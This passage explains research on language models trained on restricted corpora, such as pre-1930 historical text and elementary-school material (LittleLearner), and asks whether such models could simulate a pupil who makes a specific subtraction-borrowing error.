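Historical models are trained on much less text than modern ones. TypewriterLM's corpus contains 54 billion tokens, and the model answered 43 percent of easy school science questions correctly. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77 percent correctly. Unfamiliar language accounts for part of such gaps. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen's fell from 66 to 54 percent.

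Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions of scanned texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

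A restricted model's weakness makes it harder to use as a standard, because it may fail a question for reasons unrelated to the missing knowledge. Levine and colleagues therefore also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

### A corpus for a pupil who cannot borrow

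A cutoff date can't limit a model to what a child knows, since books from 1913 contain plenty of advanced mathematics. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) restricted the training text by school level instead. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools, which children usually leave at about age 11, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on them. Its answer to a question about Schrödinger's cat was "a cat with two faces".

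The filter removed pages with too many words that people learn after age 12, then used classifiers to estimate the school level of the rest. Further steps removed algebraic notation and pages containing terms typical of higher grades. On a test set of school texts, it let through nothing above elementary level, but it rejected about 65 percent of the elementary material. On a second set, it kept 2.5 percent of 6,000 passages for older pupils, though only three of the ones it kept clearly contained advanced concepts.

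The resulting model is not much like a child. It was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn these in the opposite order. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as "a digital 12-year-old". It also barely responded to teaching. A version trained to chat solved 6.0 percent of maths problems above elementary level, and 5.9 percent when the prompt included worked examples. Written explanations made no difference either. Many simulated pupils learn too easily, but a trainee teacher could teach this one almost nothing. A larger model might learn more from its input.

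LittleLearner was also trained on text about borrowing. In one of its elementary-level test problems, a restaurant starts with 573 oranges and uses 228, which requires borrowing because 3 is smaller than 8. The correct answer is 345, but Raphael would say 355. To build a model of Raphael this way, a developer would have to remove one skill from third-grade arithmetic and keep the rest. Deleting lessons on borrowing would not be enough, because ordinary text is full of solved examples, such as a biography of someone who was born in 1965 and died in 2003 at the age of 38.

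Even with a perfectly filtered corpus, a model might still learn the skill, because it can work out some things it was never shown. The model in *Introducing talkie*, trained on text that predates digital computers, was given several short Python programs, including one that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward by five. It then wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. If a model never learned borrowing, a developer would still have to teach it Raphael's rule.

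A restricted model may be more useful as a comparison than as a simulated pupil. Researchers could train two small models on text that differs only in whether it includes subtraction with borrowing, then give both models the same problems and lessons.
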